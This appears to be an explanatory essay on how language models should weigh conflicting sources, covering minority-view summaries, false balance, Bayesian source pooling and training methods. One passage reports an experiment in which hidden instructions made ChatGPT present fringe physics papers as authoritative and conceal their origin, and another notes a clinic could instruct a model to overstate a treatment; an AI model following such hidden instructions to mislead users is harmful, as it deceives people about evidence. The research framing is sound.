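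This mistake especially harms views with a small literature. Five abstracts that don't mention raiders are evidence against a raid only to the extent that they would have mentioned raiders if there had been any, and an abstract about soil chemistry probably wouldn't. A system that kept searching and recorded what it found agreed with the curators on about 80% of the claims.

### Which opinions survive a summary?

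The clearest evidence that models under-represent minorities comes from summaries of public opinion and film reviews, so it applies to scholarship only by analogy. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 1,000 Americans gave their opinions on tariffs, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed their lives. Both groups also said whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. Eighteen models summarised the opinions, and a separate program, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

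All 18 models represented self-described minorities less well than everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers instead used software to find opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain these gaps.

The two methods identified largely different people. Many people who felt they were in a minority had expressed a common view hesitantly, such as that they weren't sure about tariffs. Some people with very unusual reasons didn't realise their reasons were unusual. A scholarly summary could likewise omit a view because its supporters write cautiously or because their argument fits no familiar category.

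A short summary of 1,000 opinions can't cover a rare opinion as fully as a common one, so even a proportional summary would have some gap in coverage. How large that gap should be is less clear. The study shows that minority opinions get less coverage, but it doesn't show that they get less than their proportional share.

In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy on film reviews. Their system first records whether each critic liked the plot, the acting and so on. It then finds the overall description that conflicts least with the reviews. A language model writes the summary only after these steps. Another model marked the summaries out of 10 for how well they preserved disagreement between critics.

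This raised the score of the small model LLaMA-3B from 1.2 to 6.4, compared with having the language model combine the reviews itself, but lowered GPT-5's from 6.7 to 5.1. One possible reason is that the description with the least total conflict tends to follow the majority. If seven critics praise a plot and three dislike it, "good plot" conflicts with three reviews and "bad plot" with seven. A capable model can report this split if it reads the reviews, but not if it receives only "good plot". For scholarship, the intermediate record would have to keep the minority's position and reasons.

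How even-handed a model is also depends on its task. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models questions on which people disagree. Most were about ethics, taste and social norms, but some were unsolved scientific problems. The models were fairly neutral when they answered the questions themselves, if the prompt offered neutrality as an option. They took sides much more often when they judged other answers or a debate. Developers often use models as judges during training, so a one-sided judge could teach another model to favour the same side.

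### Pressure from the fringe

A model that tries to be fair to minority views may give a fringe view too much credit. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether users can push models to do this by expressing doubt. Cheon asked three small open models questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution, varying the degree of scepticism in the prompt.

None of the models shifted to presenting settled science as one view among several. On climate change, Llama's use of phrases asserting the consensus nearly tripled when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen's use of them rose less, and Mistral's hardly changed. Cheon also found that sceptical and neutral prompts were hard to tell apart from Mistral's internal activity, so Mistral's responses may have stayed steady because it didn't detect the doubt.

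Llama did worse on vaccines, where scepticism slightly weakened its rebuttals of myths. In longer conversations about climate change, it stated basic facts less firmly but rebutted myths more firmly. These results come from counting phrases or rating assertiveness, so they don't show how the models' credences changed. A user's doubt alone is not evidence about the climate, so it should barely change a model's credence. A model that becomes more certain when someone disagrees is also making a mistake, even if its conclusion is correct.

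Fringe documents can have a much larger effect if someone also tells the model to trust them. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) built two versions of ChatGPT and gave each one ten papers from viXra, an online archive known for alternative theories. One set concerned gravitational waves and the other the fine structure constant, which describes the strength of electromagnetic forces. They told both versions to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that led back to viXra.

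Two physicists marked the answers out of 10. On whether a deeper law explains the fine structure constant, they gave ordinary ChatGPT 6 and 10, and the altered version 1 and 1. On whether gravitational waves exist, they gave the ordinary version 7 and 9, and the altered version 1 and 0. The altered answers were fluent and detailed, and a new user could not have seen the instructions that produced them.

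The experiment shows that it takes little work to make a language model argue convincingly for fringe physics, since choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject. It doesn't show that ten fringe papers would mislead a model that could compare them with other work. Collins and colleagues argue that scientists learn from one another what not to read, and that language models lack this experience. They attribute ordinary ChatGPT's reasonably good answers to these questions to the dominance of mainstream physics in online text. That protection would be weaker for subjects where most online text comes from the fringe.

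### False balance and due weight

False balance means presenting a well-supported view and a poorly supported one as if they were equally credible. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff described how American newspapers did this with global warming. Reporters who followed the norm of quoting both sides made scientists seem far more divided than they were.

Under Wikipedia's due weight rule, articles should represent all significant views published in reliable sources, in proportion to how prominent each view is in those sources. A view's popularity with the public or with Wikipedia's editors doesn't matter. By a test that goes back to Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, it should be easy to support a majority view from standard reference works and to name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. A view with extremely few supporters generally doesn't belong on Wikipedia, even if it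 is true, except perhaps in an article about the view itself.

Applied to the abandoned town, the rule would keep the energy lines out of the main article and give the raid a short passage. It would help less with the crop-failure explanation if decades of reliable but outdated books still blame the flood, because a view's prominence in print can lag behind expert opinion. Anyone applying the rule must also judge which sources are reliable, and that judgement is largely what keeps out fringe views.

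### Should a view get space in proportion to its credence?

A simple policy would be to give each view space in proportion to its probability of being true. Readers often treat space as a sign of credibility, so this would give them roughly the right impression. It would also limit a writer's freedom to promote a favourite theory.

A description signals how likely a view is, but it also helps the reader understand the view, check it or act on it. Suppose geologists' evidence supports a 5% credence that a fault under a planned dam is active. If it is active, an ordinary dam will fail and cause $400 million of damage. Reinforcing the dam would prevent this and cost $10 million. The expected loss without reinforcement is 0.05 × $400 million = $20 million, so the engineers should reinforce the dam even though the fault is probably inactive. If a 200-word answer gave each view space in proportion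 to its credence, it would spend only ten words on the possibility that the fault is active, even though that possibility should decide the design.

A view can also be worth describing because the reader asked about it. Someone who asks whether a vaccine causes autism needs to hear where the idea came from and why researchers reject it, even though its credence is far below 5%. A claim that nobody disputes, however, may need only one sentence. If a question has fifty rival theories with a credence of 0.1% each, an answer can reasonably mention that they exist without describing any.

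The strongest objection to describing an unlikely view at length is that the length makes it seem more likely, whatever the writer intended. Journalists and encyclopedia editors have good reason to worry about this, since they rarely put a probability on a disputed theory. A language model can state one, so it doesn't have to use length to show how likely a view is. A vivid account will still sway some readers, which is a reason to put the probability next to the view instead of at the end of the answer.

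A reader may want to know what share of experts hold a view as well as the probability the model assigns to it. For the town, a model could write: "The harvests probably failed (about 85%). Roughly one specialist in ten thinks that raiders burned the town, because archaeologists found charred timbers there. But the timbers date from a generation after the last tax payment, so this explanation has only about a 5% chance of being right." The raid gets more words than the crop failure, but the percentages make clear which explanation is more likely.

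## Which rule should a model use?

Suppose a user asks a model whether a new treatment for tinnitus works, and a search returns twelve documents. Nine popular articles, all based on one press release, report that it does. Three specialist reports conclude that it doesn't. Before reading any of them, the model gives the treatment a 50% chance of working.

### One case under every rule

| Rule | Calculation | Credence that the treatment works |
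|---|---|---|
| Count documents | 9/12 | 75% |
| Treat all twelve as independent, each with reliability 0.65 | 9 × 0.619 - 3 × 0.619 = 3.71 | 98% |
| Same reliability, but group the articles by origin | 0.619 - 3 × 0.619 = -1.24 | 22% |
| Weight by expertise (articles 0.55, specialists 0.80), no grouping | 9 × 0.201 - 3 × 1.386 = -2.35 | 9% |
| Weight by expertise and group by origin | 0.201 - 3 × 1.386 = -3.96 | 2% |
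| The same, with a correlation of 0.5 between the specialists' errors | 0.201 - 1.5 × 1.386 = -1.88 | 13% |

Every row except the first adds log-odds, starting from zero because the prior is 50%. A report's weight is 0.619 if its reliability is 0.65, 0.201 if it is 0.55, and 1.386 if it is 0.80.

In the last row, the effective-number formula counts the three specialists as 1.5 independent ones. The formula is approximate for yes/no reports. If the specialists repeat one shared answer on half of all questions and work independently on the rest, the exact credence is 16%.

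The 75% in the first row is only a share of documents. It would be the same if the journalists had tossed coins.

Counting the nine articles as one piece of evidence accounts for the whole fall from 98% to 22%. It removes eight weights of 0.619, or 4.95 in total. With expert weights, each article already counts for little, so grouping them removes only 1.61 and the credence falls from 9% to 2%.

Grouping is still necessary with expert weights. If the specialists were right only 60% of the time, the credence would be 64% without grouping and 27% with it. Even if they were right 80% of the time, the credence without grouping would pass 50% once there were 21 rewrites of the press release and reach 98% with 40.

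### What each rule gets right

Counting how many sources support each answer requires no judgement of their authority. Anyone can check a count, whereas a developer who ranks sources can slant the answer, deliberately or not. Ai and colleagues prove that when sources are independent and equally accurate, a majority vote picks the right answer at least as often as any other method. But the vote alone doesn't determine how confident the model should be in that answer.

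Counting also goes wrong if it includes only the documents that support a claim. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) gives an example in which a claim starts at 20% probability, and each source asserts it 90% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If two of three sources assert the claim, its probability rises to 39%. If two of six do, it falls to 0.1%, because the other four would probably have asserted the claim if it were true. A system that accepts every claim with two supporters would accept the claim in both cases. The problem arises only when a source's omission of the claim is informative, and a document that the search never returned doesn't count as omitting it.

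Weighting sources by expertise uses their track records. If specialists have been right four times in five and popular articles barely more than half the time, a rule that ignores the difference wastes the best information available. But enough repetition can overwhelm any fixed set of weights, as the 21 rewrites show.

Grouping by origin prevents this. Once the nine articles count as one source, a publicist could place a thousand more without changing the model's credence. But grouping alone gives every origin the same weight, so the press release counts for as much as a specialist's report, and three unrelated cranks outweigh two specialists.

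A model should use both expert weights and grouping because they correct different faults. It should group reports by origin, weight each group by the reliability of that origin, discount any remaining correlation, and add the total to its prior log-odds. This is Bayes' rule with estimated inputs. The estimates will often be rough, but leaving out the correlation assumes it is zero, which is usually a worse estimate.

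The popular side can still be the more probable one after grouping. If the press release accurately summarised a large, well-run trial with a reliability of 0.95, the nine articles should together get that trial's weight. The calculation in the last row of the table would then give 70% instead of 13%.

### Who chooses the experts?

In the tinnitus case, the choice of experts mostly affects how confident the answer is, though it may seem to determine the answer itself. With the articles grouped and the specialists treated as independent, the credence is 27% if the specialists are right 60% of the time and 2% if they are right 80% of the time. It rises above 50%, reversing the verdict, only if they are right less than about 52% of the time, which is little better than guessing.

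The choice can matter more when two groups both claim expertise, as with theism, where philosophers of religion and other philosophers disagree. A group's track record is then a better basis for its weight than the title of expert, because people who disagree about who deserves the title can still check how often the group's past claims held up. For the treatment, one could check how many claims in earlier press releases about medical treatments survived later trials.

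Many fields have no such record. In those fields, the model should keep the weights close together and show how much the answer depends on them. It could write, "Probably not. I'd put the chance at 2% if these specialists are as reliable as they seem, and at about 27% if they are only slightly better than chance."

Giving every source equal weight instead of ranking them still assumes that a press release and a clinical report are equally likely to be right, but nobody has to defend that assumption. A developer who sets weights for millions of readers should publish them so that people outside the company can test them.

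### Can a model know where reports came from?

Bara's proof shows that the reports alone aren't always enough to determine whether they share an origin, but in the tinnitus case the model doesn't need to establish this with certainty.

Suppose the model finds no sign of the press release and assigns only a 10% chance to the nine articles sharing an origin. Nine independent articles, each right 55% of the time, would all agree only about 0.5% of the time, whereas copies always agree. The agreement therefore raises the chance of a shared origin to 95%. Weighing both possibilities, the model should multiply the odds by 1.29, which is close to the 1.22 for a single article and far from the 6.09 for nine independent ones. The final credence is 14% instead of 13%.

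The result depends on the articles being weak sources. Nine independent articles that were each right 90% of the time would all agree on 39% of questions, so their agreement would raise the chance of a shared origin from 10% to only 22%. The calculation also assumes that the search would have returned any popular articles that disagreed. If the user searched for "tinnitus treatment success", agreement among the results is weak evidence about either copying or the treatment.

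### Does discounting penalise a real consensus?

Experts often agree because the evidence has convinced them. A rule that treats their agreement as suspicious would make the best-established findings look doubtful, and would give anyone who dislikes a consensus an easy way to dismiss it.

But the discount depends on whether the sources tend to make the same mistakes, and you can't tell that from their agreement alone. In 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin listed more than a dozen ways to estimate the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, including the jiggling of grains in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay. They gave similar results. A flaw in a microscope can't distort a measurement of radioactivity, so these estimates deserved almost no discount, and their agreement helped convince physicists that atoms exist.

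The danger is overestimating the correlation. With a reliability of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5, the formula limits even a thousand unanimous experts to the weight of two independent ones, or a credence of 94%. At a correlation of 0.1, the limit is ten independent experts, and the odds can exceed a million to one. A model should therefore estimate how many separate lines of evidence a field has, which matters much more than how many experts accept them. Someone who alleges groupthink should have to show that the experts share a source of error, such as instruments that fail in the same way, and not just that they studied at the same universities.

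The discount also has to apply to both sides. If all three specialists had reanalysed the same trial, they too would count as one source, and the credence would be 23%. The answer lies between 2% and 23%, depending on how far their errors overlap, and 13% is a reasonable single figure.

### When should a model trust its own judgement?

So far the model has only combined other people's conclusions. Some models can now check those conclusions, and occasionally they find mistakes.

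*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, a typical one of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, got 49 right. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions in every case. A model that deferred to the original solutions would have got those problems wrong.

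*TheoPhysEval* also describes model mistakes that look like too much deference to sources. In one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a relevant published paper although the prompt specified different data. It didn't make this mistake without web access. In another problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used a paper's formulas for five-dimensional spacetime, which they should have adapted to four dimensions. But a model can also trust itself too much. Without web access, Astra wrongly rejected two problems as impossible to solve.

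Other collections of expert answers contain errors too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of 202 physics questions from an expert-written test called Humanity's Last Exam. Of 98 answers originally marked wrong, the audit traced 86 to errors in the test, 4 to the grader and only 8 to the model. Some of the 86 may have involved faulty questions rather than wrong reference answers, so the model was not necessarily right in all of those cases.

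These results fit the rule for combining sources if the model treats its own answer as one more source. Suppose it gets 98% of calculations right, experts' written solutions are right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When their answers differ, the model is right about 83% of the time. On a yes/no medical question where the model is right 60% of the time and a specialist 80%, the model should have only 27% confidence in its own answer when they disagree.

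The physics results are weak evidence of the model's reliability on the medical question. Chandra and colleagues chose problems with definite answers, and they point out that in research such a calculation comes after someone has built a theory and found a suitable question. In their experience, agents lack a physicist's taste in problems and are poor at switching from one problem to a related, easier one. Judging whether three reports measured the right outcome in the right patients is closer to these skills than to calculation.

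A model also has to check whether its opinion adds any new evidence. If it recalculates a specialist's figures and finds that the percentages don't follow from the table, it has evidence that the specialist lacked. A general impression from training may add nothing, because it may come from the same popular articles. Suppose the model had learned from those nine articles to expect that the treatment works, and took 75% as its prior. The calculation in the last row of the table would then end at 31% instead of 13%, because the press release would be counted twice.

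A model should defer to experts when its view comes from memory, or when the answer depends on skills or observations it lacks. It should rely more on its own work when it can check each step, and when it has a good record on similar problems. If it disagrees with experts, it should give their answer next to its own and point to the step where they differ. Astra's answers changed the experts' minds because the experts could recheck their own solutions and find the errors.

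### Systems that estimate reliability first

Asking a model to explain how it weighed its sources may not reveal how it did so. In one experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, Kawada and Kellis split the model's internal activity into a part it can put into words and a part it can't. The model normally accepted 47% of suggested answers. Swapping in both parts from another state cut this to zero, as did swapping only the part it can't put into words, while swapping only the part it can changed nothing. This is one small, older model, but the result is a good reason to do the weighting in a separate program, where people can inspect it.

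A program needs to get the weights from somewhere. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, propose a system called RA-RAG that estimates them without any known answers. It works in three steps:

1. A language model answers a set of practice questions from each source's documents separately, or replies "I don't know" if they contain nothing relevant. The system discards answers whose words don't appear in the documents, since the model may have produced them from memory.
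2. The system estimates each source's reliability by truth discovery. A source that matches the weighted majority on a share w of its answers gets a weight of Nw - 1, where N is the number of sources.
3. For a new question, the system goes down the list from the most reliable source until it has found enough sources with something relevant, and these take a weighted vote.

Hwang and colleagues report that RA-RAG consistently did better than the alternatives they tried, but its weights suit the tinnitus case badly. Suppose the twelve documents come from twelve sources, and the system has estimated their reliabilities correctly. With N = 12, a popular article gets a weight of 5.6 and a specialist 8.6, so the articles outweigh the specialists by 50.4 to 25.8. The earlier method that Hwang and colleagues adapted multiplies by the number of possible answers instead of N. With two answers, the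 weights are 0.1 and 0.6, and the specialists outweigh the articles by 1.8 to 0.9. Hwang and colleagues note that N can be smaller in practice, and for a yes/no question it clearly should be.

Like other truth discovery methods, RA-RAG can rate sources as reliable when they agree only because they copied each other. It chooses its final answer by vote, so it doesn't attach a credence to that answer.

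### Separating reading from arithmetic

Wu instead splits the work between a language model and a fixed formula. The model reads each source separately, though it may see a summary of earlier ones, and fills in four fields: what the source supports, a grade for how reliable the reading is, the reason for the grade, and where the evidence came from. The grade depends on observable features, such as whether the source is long enough to be informative, because models' own statements of confidence are poorly calibrated. The formula then adds up the log-odds, applying the discount in the last row of the tinnitus table separately to each group of sources that share an origin. The formula can also return no conclusion, which a model that has to write an answer rarely does.

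Wu tested separate reading on a company's records, where the task was to identify why each case ended as it did. With separate reading, 82% of the reasons the model gave were right, compared with 65% when it read everything in one prompt. But separate reading found only 46% of the right reasons, compared with 61% for the single prompt. The two approaches tied on the main score when Wu added a fallback based on the most common reasons. With only 33 test cases, none of these differences is well established. More importantly, the system in use adds up hand-set weights. Wu derived the log-odds formula but has not deployed it.

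A model that reads the nine articles one at a time can record that an article cites a press release, but it can't detect that all nine contain the same odd phrase. The formula can group the articles only after they have been compared with each other.

Reducing each document to a probability can also destroy information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which connector arrived. If there are two equally common types, each agent gives a match a probability of 50%, whichever type it has seen. No pooling rule can determine from two reports of 50% whether the connectors match, although the two facts together settle the question.

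The same can happen with the treatment. One document might mention that the trial used hearing tests from a particular clinic, and another that the clinic's equipment was faulty. Neither document alone is evidence about the treatment, but together they undermine the trial.

Chu and Shen measured how much accuracy is lost when agents share probabilities instead of facts. When three agents had separate sensor readings with independent errors, pooling their probabilities and correcting for shared information gave exactly the right answer in all 32 possible cases. When agents had to compare an order with a product, pooled probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When the agents passed on the facts instead, a model that read those facts got all 60 right.

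Passing on more facts doesn't always help, because the recipient still has to use them. In one test, one agent held a table and another knew which entry mattered. When Qwen3.5-27B received a compressed table of 1,024 entries, it found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. It found the right entry in all 25 when it could reason for longer, and also when the agent with the table first received the question and sent back only the relevant entry.

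A good system for conflicting documents would therefore need three stages. One model reads each document and records its claims and origin. A second model compares the documents, groups those with a shared origin, looks for facts that matter only in combination, and queries the first model for details when necessary. A program then does the arithmetic. Models such as Claude Opus 5.5 can do the arithmetic when the prompt states how the documents depend on each other, so the main benefit of the program is that anyone can see which weights it used. No study described here has tested all three stages together.

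### Training on Bayesian answers

Another option is to train the model to weigh evidence correctly without a separate program. Qiu, Sha and colleagues tested this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). In their task, a model recommends flights to a simulated user over five rounds. In each round, it picks one of three flights, then learns which one the user preferred. To do well, it has to infer how much the user cares about price, duration and other features.

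The researchers also wrote a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. They then trained copies of several small models, either on the flights that users actually preferred or on the program's recommendations. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Assistant | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|
| Original model | 37% |
| Trained on the users' true choices | 61% |
| Trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations | 76% |
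| The Bayesian program itself | 81% |

The program often guessed wrong in early rounds, yet the model learned more from its guesses than from the right answers. A plausible reason is that the right answer in round one depends on preferences that nobody could have inferred yet, while the program's guess reflects the available evidence. Models trained on its guesses also did better at recommending hotels and choosing products in an online shop, where an exact Bayesian program would be hard to write.

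Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined these models more closely. The model trained on Bayesian recommendations made the same choice as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on true choices. Its uncertainty also matched the program's better, with a correlation of 0.61 instead of 0.30. Transferring the Bayesian-trained model's internal beliefs about the user to the other model improved that model's choices, though not to the Bayesian-trained model's level. Both models were still more decisive than the program, putting more probability on their chosen flight than the evidence justified.

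A developer could generate cases of conflicting documents in which some reports are copies and others are independent, compute the exact credence for each case, and train a model to state it. The puzzles that Shao and colleagues wrote would be a natural starting point. But the model would learn the assumptions used to compute the credences. If a Bayesian program treated every document as independent, a model trained on its output would learn to consistently answer 98% in the tinnitus case.

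The prior needs as much care as the updating. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues gave models sequences of tosses from biased coins. The models broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, and most of their errors came from badly calibrated priors. Qiu and colleagues' result for untrained models was less favourable, perhaps because tracking heads and tails is much easier than inferring preferences from choices. In the last row of the tinnitus table, a prior of 90% instead of 50% would raise the final confidence from 13% to 58%, even with no error in the updating.

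### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers also publish rules that influence how models handle disputes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to base factual answers on reliable sources and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On topics with several perspectives, models should describe the significant views fairly, give the best arguments for each, and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Where there is no valid opposing view, they should answer plainly, without false neutrality.

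This clearly rules out giving the press release three quarters of the answer just because it produced three quarters of the documents. It is less clear what a model should do when acceptance and evidence conflict. The passage doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. If most patients have read and believe the popular articles, the treatment is widely accepted by the public even though specialists reject it.

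The passage also concerns how much attention to give each side, which is different from how much credence to give it. A model could describe both sides in the right proportions and still tell the user that the treatment has a 75% chance of working. A more useful guideline would have the model state its credence, how the experts divide, and which reports share an origin.

The objective point of view is a default that users and developers can change. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the person using it may not know about the instruction. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some forms of intentional deception, but if a clinic that sells the tinnitus treatment gave the model a similar instruction, the confidence it stated to patients would no longer come from any rule for combining evidence.

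OpenAI continues to revise its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). This matters for disputed claims because users often include them in their questions as premises. Someone who asks how soon the treatment will start to work assumes that the press release is right, and a model that gives its claim a credence of 13% should say so before it discusses timing.
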